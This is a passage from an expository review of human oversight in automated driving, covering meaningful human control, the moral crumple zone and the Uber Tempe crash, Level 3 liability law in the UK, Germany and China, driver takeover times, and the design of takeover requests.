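Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues later translated the two conditions into four properties that designers can act on. First, designers should define a "moral ODD", the set of situations in which it is morally acceptable for the system to operate, and keep the system within it. Second, the person and the system should have compatible models of the situation and of each other. Third, people should have enough ability and authority to control the outcome. Fourth, every action of the system should be traceable to a human who knows they are responsible.

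George and colleagues tried to measure the last three of these properties in drivers in the simulator study introduced in the previous section. The participants, aged 23 to 36 and from Delft University of Technology, wore a virtual reality headset and repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way country road. The car drove at a constant 50 km/h, and the participants had a steering wheel but no pedals. In each of eight automated trials, the system steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, so the driver had to prevent the collision.

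In half of these trials the driver and the system shared the steering. In the other half, a firm enough push on the wheel gave the driver full control, and the system took over again after the driver relaxed. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much control they had, whether the car understood them, whether they understood it, whether they were working together and how responsible they felt.

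With shared steering, drivers reacted faster, used less force and had more time to spare before a collision with the motorcyclist. George and colleagues had also predicted 15 links between behaviour and ratings, but found only one. The more the driver and the system steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (p = 0.001). One of 15 tests could easily pass by chance, but this result is strong enough to remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

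Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted later to the failure reported more control, perhaps because a late correction has to be larger and so feels more like steering. This is a serious problem for certifying control by asking drivers about it. The "understanding" was also an illusion, since the system followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to anyone. The study covered only partial automation and included no takeover requests, so it is still unclear whether these measures would work for a fallback user at Level 3. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary evidence for the method and don't generalise from them to drivers at large.

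Participants rated their responsibility fairly high with both kinds of steering. The experimenters had told them that the system might fail and that they had to intervene. This seems to have been enough for them to accept responsibility, even where the system made that responsibility harder to carry out.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up with the blame for an accident because they were the nearest human to it, even though they had only limited control over what the system did. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979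 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both concentrated on operator error and paid less attention to how the systems had presented information to the operators.

In a moral crumple zone, the blame falls on someone who doesn't deserve it, or at least shouldn't bear it alone. This differs from the better-known worry about a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed.

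The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is the usual test case. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving system hit and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, had the job of watching the road and intervening if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019. Uber's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its classification of her kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time it changed, the system discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside a crossing. When the system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid sudden stops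 for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, and had earlier cut the crew from two people to one.

Vasquez had been looking at a phone for much of the trip. The NTSB named this failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

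Vasquez faced criminal charges, but Uber did not. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled out of court with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

The outcome fits Elish's pattern in that the criminal law punished only the person in the driver's seat, while those who had designed the one-second delay and removed the second operator faced no charges. It fits less well in that Vasquez had a working brake pedal and was there to use it, which is more than limited control. Defenders of the comparison reply that people can't stay vigilant for hours when they almost never have to intervene, and that Uber knew this. Calvert and colleagues quote ship's officers who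 describe supervising an automatic positioning system as "99% boredom and 1% panic". The difficulty of staying vigilant is a good reason to blame Uber more, but it only partly excuses Vasquez, because it explains a wandering mind better than it explains watching a video on a phone.

A Level 3 user would be a much clearer example of a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for a failure they had little control over. In the collision with the lorry, the user was watching a film because the car allowed it, and had four seconds to understand the situation. Whether the user is blamed depends on the law.

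### Who is liable while the system drives

The UK has the most detailed law on this. Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the "user-in-charge", a person who is in an authorised vehicle and in position to control it, but is not controlling it, while its automated feature is on. This person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. They keep many of a driver's other responsibilities, including their own fitness to drive, tolls, and where the car is standing if they choose to leave it. They lose the immunity if they tamper with the car so that the feature works where it is not supposed to.

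The Act calls the takeover request a "transition demand" and gives the user a "transition period" to respond. Throughout that period, the car must keep driving itself safely and legally. If the period in the lorry case had been ten seconds, the user would be immune, and the car would have broken the requirements by holding its speed. A user who grabbed the wheel in the third second and still hit the lorry would also keep the immunity if they steered at least as well as a careful and competent driver could have in the circumstances.

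The user's immunity ends when the transition period does, but they regain it if the crash happens because the car failed to deal safely with a user who did not respond. The user has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not run out. But to rely on the car's failure, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the point, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

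A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the legal standard, and the government can suspend the authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer of a vehicle that was driving itself pays injured people first, so they do not have to wait for fault to be settled. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

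Most of this is not yet in operation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*, the offence of tampering was widened to cover driving software on 1 January 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that permits for automated passenger services followed on 15 May. From 7 January 2027, sellers may not call a car "self-driving" or "driverless" unless it officially qualifies. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026).

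Nobody in Britain can be a user-in-charge yet, because the government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until a statement of safety principles takes effect. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the draft statement still needs Parliament's approval after a consultation that ended in September.

German law has covered Level 3 since 2017, and under the Road Traffic Act anyone who switches on the system remains the driver. That driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay when the system issues a takeover request or when it is obvious that the system can no longer handle the situation. The law grants no formal immunity, but a driver who has kept to these duties is not at fault and so should escape punishment. The law does not define "without undue delay" in seconds, so in the lorry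 case a court would have to decide whether four seconds was long enough.

In Germany, a vehicle's registered keeper is liable for a crash regardless of fault and must carry insurance. The driver is also liable unless they can show that they were not at fault. The 2017 reform doubled the maximum compensation for deaths and injuries caused while the system was driving, to €10 million per crash. Product liability claims against the manufacturer usually come from the keeper's insurer, which tries to recover what it has paid. The keeper remains strictly liable while the system is driving, so iChongqing, a Chinese news site, overstates the manufacturer's position when it describes a dual-track system in which manufacturers take on more direct liability during that time.

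Under China's draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, the manufacturer or importer would have to deal with the violation if an automated vehicle breaks a traffic rule while its system is on, as Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) reports. The company would be exempt only if it proved that the violation had nothing to do with the automated function, according to an unofficial *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*. A car with only driver assistance would count as an ordinary car, so its driver would remain responsible. NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) calls the revision the first comprehensive one in over two decades. It had its first reading in August 2026 and public comment closed on 26 September, but the text may still change.

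Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, discusses both crashes and violations and reads the draft as moving liability to carmakers for Level 3 systems. The draft's text does not go that far on crashes. Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on these provisions, told Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* that the provisions do not fully address civil compensation, product liability or criminal liability. Zheng also said the handover between system and person remains an unresolved problem. If the user in the lorry case switched the system off by touching the wheel one second before the impact, the draft has no rule like Britain's to protect them.

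In all three countries, the outcome may depend on a record of who was driving at a particular second, and the manufacturer usually holds that record. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes access to this data as one of the most significant issues for British insurers. iChongqing reports that users in China often cannot see the key data and have to rely on the carmaker's analysis. Zheng has warned that carmakers could tamper with their systems after an accident to avoid liability. German law addresses part of the problem by requiring a Level 3 car to store the time and its position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, and whenever the car asks the driver to take over.

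## How long does a driver need to take over?

In the collision with the lorry, the user had four seconds to switch from watching a film to driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, whose mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds. This doesn't establish that four seconds is enough. Takeover time ends at the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal input, which may come before the driver understands the situation, and the average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers took.

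### From the alert to stable driving

A takeover begins with an alert, usually a sound together with a message on the dashboard. The driver looks up at the road, puts down whatever they are holding, and moves their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals. They also have to understand how fast the car is going, where the other vehicles are, and why the system is handing over control, ideally before they choose whether to brake, steer or carry on. Their driving becomes stable some time after their first deliberate input, once they are holding their lane and speed and watching the road as a manual driver would.

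These stages overlap. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023) found that the order and timing of actions varied between drivers. In 72 per cent of takeovers, the driver first looked at the instrument cluster, before reaching for the wheel and pedals. All the drivers had switched off the automation within 10 seconds.

UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers* gives times for most of the stages. UDV, the accident research body of Germany's insurers, tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator. After a very distracting drive, 90 per cent of them looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands and feet in place within 6 to 7 seconds, and switched off the system within 7 to 8 seconds. But 90 per cent had glanced at the mirror and the speedometer only after 12 to 15 seconds, and UDV treats those glances as a sign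 that a driver understands the situation. Some of them were probably in charge of the car for several seconds before they knew its speed or what was behind it.

Drivers touch the controls for many reasons, so researchers need a rule for when an input is deliberate. The usual rule is 2 degrees of steering or 10 per cent of brake pedal travel, whichever comes first. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) set these thresholds in *Take over! How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* because they judged that smaller steering movements only steady the car and lighter braking barely slows it. Other researchers use a threshold for steering acceleration, or count the press of a button that switches the system off, so averages from different studies don't always refer to the same moment.

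The time budget runs from the takeover request to the moment the system stops driving or reaches its limit. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, call whatever remains of it after the first input the takeover buffer:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

A driver who takes 3 seconds of a 7-second budget to take over has a 4-second buffer in which to brake or change lanes. If the driver takes 8 seconds, the car reaches the obstacle or the end of its operational design domain (ODD) before the driver has taken over.

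### Five seconds or seven

The 7-second budget that many later experiments adopted goes back to Gold's study. In a motion simulator, 32 BMW employees travelled at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while doing a visual search task on a screen. The experimenters told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead suddenly moved into the middle lane and revealed a crash in the right-hand lane. The alert sounded at the same moment, 5 seconds from impact for half of the participants and 7 seconds for the rest. They could stop or move into the empty middle lane. A separate group drove the same route manually, without an alert.

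Drivers given 5 seconds to take over braked after 2.06 seconds and steered after 2.27, on average. With 7 seconds, these times rose to 3.10 and 3.65. Takeover time, measured to whichever input came first, averaged 2.10 seconds for drivers given 5 seconds and 2.89 for those given 7, which left 2.9 and 4.1 seconds for the manoeuvre. Drivers therefore used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds to get ready and decide.

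The faster group generally drove worse. Its members checked their mirrors and looked over their shoulders less often. They also used the brake more, which Gold and colleagues interpret as a way to gain time when a driver has not yet decided what to do. Three of them made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Even with 7 seconds, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The experimenters had not put a car in the blind spot, so skipping this check could not cause a collision there.

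Both groups also braked and swerved much harder than the manual drivers. Their peak acceleration averaged 6.8 m/s² with 5 seconds to take over and 5.7 with 7, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 for manual drivers who had the same time. The difference between 5 and 7 seconds was not statistically significant (p = 0.42), and after exclusions those groups had only 15 and 13 participants. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people drive badly just after automation much better than the claim that 7 seconds is enough. Gold and colleagues still saw effects of automation at 7 seconds.

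Judging roughly from these times, a user who braked after 2.06 seconds, the average in Gold's 5-second group, would have had about 48 metres left, and firm braking needs 52. Unless they braked harder or steered round the lorry, they would still have hit it, though they would have slowed to about 24 km/h.

### How researchers score a takeover

Because a quick response can be a panicked one, researchers also measure takeover quality. One common measure is the minimum time to collision, which is the lowest value during the takeover of the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. A car 100 metres from a stationary lorry at 120 km/h has a time to collision of 3 seconds. Another measure is the combined acceleration, √(braking² + sideways²), which shows how much of the tyres' grip the driver used. A driver who brakes at 5 m/s² while swerving with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² has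 a combined acceleration of 6.4 m/s², and would be close to skidding on a wet road.

Researchers also count collisions and record how far the car drifts in its lane. Some measure drivers' heart rate or ask them how stressful the takeover was. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in use and no accepted standard for combining them.

The choice of score matters because the same takeover can do well on one and badly on another. Braking hard keeps the minimum time to collision long, which looks safe, but it is unpleasant for the driver and dangerous for anyone following closely. A driver who changes lanes smoothly without looking would score excellently on measures of the car's movements if the lane happened to be empty, and only an eye tracker or an observer would detect the problem. A single score can therefore make a bad takeover look good, and a study that reports only takeover time doesn't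 measure quality.

### What makes people slower or faster

The 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined had 4,556 participants and reported 520 average takeover times, from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown. To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues first compared conditions within the same study, with these average differences:

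| Condition | Change in mean takeover time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget rather than a shorter one | +1.35 s | Statistically significant |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | Statistically significant |
| Eyes closed beforehand rather than alert with no task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Other traffic rather than none | +0.49 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Hands-free visual task rather than no task | +0.29 s | Statistically significant |
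| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Second takeover rather than the first | −1.00 s | Statistically significant |

Drivers take over much sooner when the situation is urgent. Takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds in very urgent conditions, mostly those with a collision 8 seconds away or less, and 3.95 seconds when nothing was pressing. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing drivers' ability to act from their motivation. People with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel. Takeover time therefore partly reflects how urgent drivers think the situation is, so an average from an emergency can't simply be used to decide how much time to allow for a calm handover.

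Holding a phone or tablet slows drivers mainly because they have to move their arms. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, moving from the task to the controls took longer than noticing and processing the alert. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted statistically for other differences between studies, the effect of a handheld device shrank to about a 26 per cent increase in takeover time, which raises a typical urgent takeover from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds. They still conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices where takeovers can be urgent, and suggest a mounted screen as safer.

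Traffic adds time because the driver has more to look at. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and others, tabulated by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Older drivers were no slower, at 2.41 and 3.41 seconds. In another experiment, where drivers were reading and the takeover was not urgent, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, although older people react more slowly in simple tests. They suggest that older drivers may compensate by acting early even when they don't need to. Few studies have included anyone over 80.

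Published averages for takeover time include many responses from drivers who had just practised, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition. Drivers take over about a second faster the second time, so a commuter whose car has not issued a takeover request in months would probably be slower than the published averages.

Evidence on drowsiness is limited. Zhang and colleagues left it out of the model because papers often didn't record how sleepy the drivers were. The result for closed eyes suggests that rest alone adds more than a second to takeover time, but it doesn't show how long a sleeping driver would take. Some experiments also had drivers who never responded, and reporting a mean only for those who did makes the results look better than they were.

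### Taking over without a deadline

Most experiments put a hazard on the road. In everyday use, many takeovers will happen because the car is about to leave the motorway, and the driver can choose when to take over. Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, studied this kind of takeover in a simulator. Twenty-six people travelled at 70 miles per hour, and a voice repeatedly asked them to resume control. They had no time limit, so they could wait until they felt safe.

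The median takeover time was 4.57 seconds when drivers had nothing else to do and 6.06 seconds when they were reading a magazine. Eriksson timed when drivers pressed a button on a tablet, rather than when they steered or braked. The slowest response was 25.75 seconds without the magazine and 20.99 with it. The median across 25 earlier papers that Eriksson reviewed was only 2.47 seconds. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues put the extra time drivers take without time pressure at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what the driver was doing.

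A slow response in this experiment isn't necessarily a failure. The participants were allowed to wait, and someone who spends 20 seconds finishing a paragraph and looking round may then drive very well. But some of them would not have been ready if the system had given them only 7 seconds. Eriksson argues that designers should cater for drivers from the 5th to the 95th percentile, as they do for body size. That range may be too narrow for takeover times. A tall driver in a cramped seat is uncomfortable, but the one driver in twenty who is slower than the 95th percentile would leave the car with nobody steering it.

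### Simulators and real roads

Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. Simulators let experimenters safely put every participant through the same crash, but participants who know that nothing can hit them may have less reason to hurry.

Eriksson repeated the self-paced test on two English motorways with 12 people in a Tesla. The median time to resume control fell from 4.56 seconds in the simulator to 3.08 seconds on the road, although the slowest driver took 15.41 seconds. Other differences between the tests could account for part of the 1.5-second drop in the median. The Tesla drivers had taken extra training, and they had to supervise the car because its system was not Level 3. They could also take over with a stalk, the brake or the wheel, whereas the simulator had buttons on a touchscreen.

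Eriksson nevertheless argues that the simulator reproduces the pattern of real takeovers, partly because times on the road and in the simulator had a correlation of 0.97. This is weak support because the analysis sorted each set of times from shortest to longest before comparing them, and almost any two sets of numbers correlate strongly after that. The other argument is that both groups gave similar ratings for workload and the system's usefulness, but this is not much stronger because the road group had only 12 people.

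Faster times also appear in manufacturers' records. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers that four companies reported, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. These times may not apply to Level 3 users either. Google's figure of 0.84 seconds, from 272 events, came from professional test drivers whose job was to be ready to take over.

Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024) tested conditions closer to ordinary Level 3 use in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*. Thirty Volvo employees took part in a Wizard-of-Oz study on a ring road in Gothenburg, in a car with hidden controls in the back seat. Participants could see the person who was really driving, but believed he or she was only supervising the automation. They were free to use their phones or read. Each participant received four takeover requests, which consisted of a tone and the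 message "Autopilot ending", and had 6 seconds to take control by pressing two buttons.

In manual driving, the median driver looked at the road ahead about 75 per cent of the time. With the automation on, that fell to 41 per cent, and one glance away lasted about five minutes. When the takeover request appeared, 37 per cent of drivers were looking at the road, but one second later only 8 per cent were, because most had turned to the instrument cluster to check the request. Attention to the road did not return to its manual level until about 15 seconds after the request, when the participants had already been responsible for the driving for about 9 seconds. Drivers did not noticeably improve over the four requests.

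The 15 seconds are partly due to this particular car. Its display showed a shrinking red bar and then two turquoise ones that closed together as the driver held the buttons, which must have held drivers' eyes. The road was also calm, and drivers might have looked up sooner if there had been a hazard. On the other hand, studies that stop timing at the driver's first glance at the road leave out part of the process. In three-quarters of the takeovers, the driver looked at the instrument cluster at least twice in the first 6 seconds.

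People do not always look away from the road when Level 3 automation allows it. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, put eight professional driving assessors in a Wizard-of-Oz car in Dutch traffic jams and asked them to think aloud. The assessors mostly watched the road anyway and tried to anticipate why they might have to take over, which would make takeovers quicker. But they were experts on a short trip with an experimenter beside them, and repeated use could well make ordinary drivers more relaxed. In a simulator study that Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten cite, people trusted the system more and looked at the road less over six sessions.

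On real roads, drivers may press the button or touch the brake sooner than they do in a simulator, but their attention takes much longer than that to recover.

### Why averages mislead

Most drivers take over quickly, but some take much longer. The mean doesn't show these slow responses, which are the most likely to end in a crash. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the average times they report to decide which time budget is safe.

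The following numbers are an illustration, and do not come from an experiment. Let takeover times have a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. The median is 3 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.5. The share of drivers who take longer than T seconds is then

share = 1 − Φ((ln T − ln 3) / 0.5)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For 7 seconds, the value in the brackets is 1.69, which leaves 4.5 per cent of drivers. For 10 seconds it is 2.41, which leaves 0.8 per cent. The mean is 3.4 seconds, so someone who knew only the mean might think that 7 seconds was twice as long as anyone needed.

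The next table adds a second requirement, that drivers should have at least 4 seconds left to act after their first input. The distances are for 130 km/h, the maximum speed under UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for Level 3 lane-keeping systems.

| Time budget | Distance covered | Drivers with no input by the end | Drivers with less than 4 s to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 253 m | 4.5% | 50% |
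| 10 s | 361 m | 0.8% | 8% |
| 15 s | 542 m | 0.06% | 0.5% |

Given 7 seconds, nearly all drivers do something in time, but half of them have less than 4 seconds to do it well. A failure rate of 0.8 per cent means 8 failures in every 1,000 takeovers, which would be a lot for a fleet of cars that hand over control every day.

A small increase in the median takeover time also causes a proportionally larger increase in the share of drivers who respond very late. If every driver were holding a phone and the median rose by 1.33 seconds, the share who had made no input after 7 seconds would rise from 4.5 to about 17 per cent.

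The assumed spread is realistic. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean takeover time was about 1.12 times the median in the 14 studies that reported both, which in a lognormal distribution implies a standard deviation of 0.48 for the logarithms. They also found that conditions with longer average times had a wider spread (r = 0.82). The distribution of the slowest responses is much less certain. Response times for drivers who have fallen asleep or fainted do not follow the same distribution as those for drivers putting down a magazine, so the real share of very late responses is probably higher than the formula gives.

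### Fixed and adaptive time budgets

The studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate suggest time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. The suggestions differ partly because the studies used different speeds, drivers and measures of success, and partly because they tested different budgets. In eight of the eleven studies, the suggested budget was the longest one tested or longer. Finding that drivers do better with 7 seconds than with 4, for example, doesn't show that 7 seconds is enough.

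Liang and colleagues subtracted typical takeover times from these recommended time budgets and got an average buffer of 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. By these recommendations, most of the budget should be for what the driver does after the first input.

A longer budget also has drawbacks. A driver who gets a request long before anything appears on the road may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues hypothesise that performance rises with the time budget, peaks, then slowly declines as people lose interest or become annoyed, but the evidence for the decline is mixed. In one study of budgets from 3 to 60 seconds, the researchers considered 10 acceptable, but in another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Researchers who looked for harm to safety from a long budget have mostly found that the benefit levels off. Pipkorn, Tivesten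 and Dozza (2022) also favour asking earlier in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*.

A fixed time budget is simple because drivers can learn how long they have and an approval authority can test whether the car provides it. But the same budget doesn't suit every situation. One study found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. A fixed budget also gives a driver who is watching the road the same time as one using a laptop.

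An adaptive system would predict how long each driver will need to take over and add a buffer. Li and others built a model that predicts this time from how visually distracted drivers are and how often they have already taken over. They later added fatigue and traffic. They tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below their chosen limit. Other teams have trained neural networks to predict takeover time from the position of the driver's hands, feet and eyes, or from signals such as sweating.

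Liang and colleagues prefer the adaptive approach, and they are probably right for comfort and efficiency. For safety, the difficulty is again the rare, very slow takeovers. The system predicts the takeover time before it issues the request, so it can't account for a driver who then drops the phone under the pedals or misreads the message. A model that is accurate on average could still shorten the time budget for someone who looks alert and then freezes. Neural networks make this harder to check because their designers often can't explain why a network predicted a short time.

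Both approaches are limited by how early the car can detect the need for a takeover. At 120 km/h, a 7-second budget requires the system to detect a problem 233 metres ahead, and a 15-second budget requires 500 metres. Detecting a broken-down lorry that far ahead is difficult when another vehicle hides it, but the car can identify a motorway exit or mapped roadworks minutes in advance. Eriksson points out that many experiments nevertheless gave drivers 12 seconds or less for roadworks and merging lanes, and sees no evident benefit in such short notice.

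The better arrangement is probably a fixed minimum takeover time that the system can lengthen but never shorten. UN Regulation No. 157 already normally requires the car to wait 10 seconds before it begins to stop itself. For a planned handover, a car that detects its user reading could request a takeover 20 or 30 seconds ahead, which would cover the 15 seconds that drivers in Gothenburg needed before they were watching the road normally again. If the sensors detected a sudden obstacle 4 seconds away, even a perfect prediction of takeover time would be of little use, and the car would have to start braking by itself.

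## How should a takeover request be designed?

A long time budget is useful only if the user notices the takeover request and understands it. Designers must choose how to alert the user, how early to start, what information to give, and what to do about the steering and any film the user is watching. *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* (Kim, 2024) reviewed 25 simulator studies of these choices. More elaborate interfaces usually helped, but some made no measurable difference and a few slowed drivers down.

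### Light, sound and vibration

A visual alert is easy to miss because the user has to be looking towards it. In *The effects of takeover request modalities on highly automated car control transitions*, Yoon, Kim and Ji (2019) tested visual, sound and vibration alerts alone and in every combination. The table shows average times for people watching a video, as given in Kim's review. The last column comes from a 2015 study by Politis and others, in which people played a game on a tablet.

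| Alert | Yoon: hands on wheel | Yoon: button pressed | Politis: button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 1.84 s | 2.42 s | 6.91 s |
| Sound | 1.61 s | 2.23 s | 2.24 s |
| Vibration | 1.64 s | 2.18 s | 2.85 s |
| Visual and sound | 1.30 s | 1.97 s | 2.12 s |
| Sound and vibration | 1.30 s | 2.05 s | 2.32 s |
| Visual and vibration | 1.54 s | 1.88 s | 2.37 s |
| All three | 1.26 s | 1.95 s | 2.21 s |

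Drivers responded most slowly to the visual alert on every measure. Adding vibration made Yoon's participants 0.54 seconds faster, and a car at 100 km/h travels 15 metres in that time. It made the tablet players more than four seconds faster, probably because they were looking down. Average response times leave out people who never respond. Yoon and colleagues found that participants who were talking on a phone or using its screen sometimes failed to take over after a purely visual alert.

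Once an alert includes sound or vibration, adding another type of signal makes little difference to how quickly users respond. The four combinations Yoon tested were within 0.17 seconds of each other in time to the button press, and their order was different for time to hands on the wheel. The better reason to combine alerts is that one can work when another fails. A user with headphones on may miss a chime, and a user leaning forward may not feel the seat vibrate.

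Combining alerts also has drawbacks. In two of the studies that Kim reviewed, drivers took over later when a visual message accompanied the sound, in one case after 4.61 seconds instead of 3.24. They may have been working out what the message meant, which isn't necessarily bad. *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA* (2022) notes that people in earlier studies found combined alerts urgent and annoying.

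A combined alert also helps users tell a takeover request from less important messages. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) proposes using vibration alone to inform users about the road, on the grounds that they are unlikely to mistake it for a takeover request, which usually combines several signals. If a car chimed, flashed and vibrated for every message, users would lose this distinction.

The type of sound matters as well. *Multimodal Displays for Take-over in Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2019) compared different sounds added to a text message while people played a game. Speech and earcons (short musical signals) worked best, and spearcons (spoken phrases sped up until they hardly sound like words) worked worst.

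Making the alert sound more urgent helps only sometimes. In a 2018 experiment from Kim's review, urgent alerts led to faster takeovers when drivers had 7 seconds but made no significant difference when they had 3, presumably because the situation was already alarming enough. In another study, drivers on bends responded more slowly to urgent cues than to calm ones.

Combining a visual alert with vibration looks promising for users who are deaf or hard of hearing, since it produced the fastest button presses in Yoon's study. But those participants also held phone conversations and responded to sounds, so the result comes from hearing people. A deaf user would also miss a spoken explanation and would need a caption or symbol readable at a glance. Age-related hearing loss usually affects high pitches first, so a shrill chime is a poor choice for older drivers. The safest design for all these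 users works with the sound off, and it would also work for anyone watching a film with headphones.

### An early notice or a single alarm

If the car has just detected an obstacle, it can only give a single urgent alarm. For a motorway exit or mapped roadworks, it can give notice first and request the takeover later. The user can then finish a paragraph, put down the tablet and look at the road before having to drive. The few studies of anticipation that Zhang and colleagues found suggest that advance notice also makes the takeover a little quicker.

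Researchers have tried or suggested several kinds of notice for takeovers. Pfleging, in *Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions*, used a countdown or a moving bar while people were busy with a phone or the car's central screen, followed by a sound and a warning in the head-up display. The warnings in *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA* began about 40 seconds before the request and used one type of signal at a time, to inform people without pressing them to act. Kim suggests ambient sound based on driving noise for scheduled takeovers, but this is an untested design idea.

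Drivers may get used to ignoring a notice, or take over at once and lose time they could have spent reading. A countdown can also keep them looking at the display when they should be looking at the road, as the shrinking bars seem to have done in the Gothenburg study, so it is probably better to place it near the driver's view of the road than on the dashboard.

*Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) compares carmakers' different approaches. Honda's system has blue indicator lights that turn orange and blink when the driver has to take over, and its request escalates. Mercedes-Benz's system shows a message on two screens, turns lights on the steering wheel red, tightens the seat belt and sounds a chime. Hua and colleagues recommend alerts that grow more intense without annoying or distracting the driver.

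### The reason, the place and the action

If a takeover request is only an alarm, the user has to look for the cause before deciding what to do. In an experiment by Forster and others, described in Kim's review, some requests added a spoken explanation after the usual tone. With the explanation, drivers looked at the road no sooner, but they put their hands on the wheel sooner and were more satisfied. The experiment had only 17 participants, but the result makes sense because the tone attracts attention and the explanation helps people decide what to do.

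A reminder about what to do can also improve a takeover without making it faster. When drivers in a 2019 study were shown "Check for hazards" during the takeover, they took over no sooner but used their mirrors more. Such a reminder is a simple way to address the skipped mirror and shoulder checks in Gold's experiment.

Other systems indicate where the hazard is or which way to go around it. Drivers steered sooner when lights or seat vibrations were directional than when they were not, and directional vibration also helped more drivers choose the correct lane.

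Augmented reality, which overlays graphics on the driver's view of the road, can change what drivers do after they take over, but it doesn't make them take over any sooner. In a 2014 experiment by Lorenz and others, the display marked either the dangerous area in red or a safe path in green. A quarter of the drivers who saw red braked to a stop without changing lanes, while none of those who saw green did. The drivers who saw green also all followed much the same path round the obstacle.

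Drivers' tendency to follow the car's recommendations is a risk as well as a benefit. A car often requests a takeover because it can't interpret the scene, and the same fault could lead it to display a green path into a lane that is not clear. Telling the driver the reason for the request is safer because it leaves the choice of path to the driver. The car should recommend a particular action only when independent information, such as a map of the roadworks, supports it.

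### What eight driving assessors wanted to know

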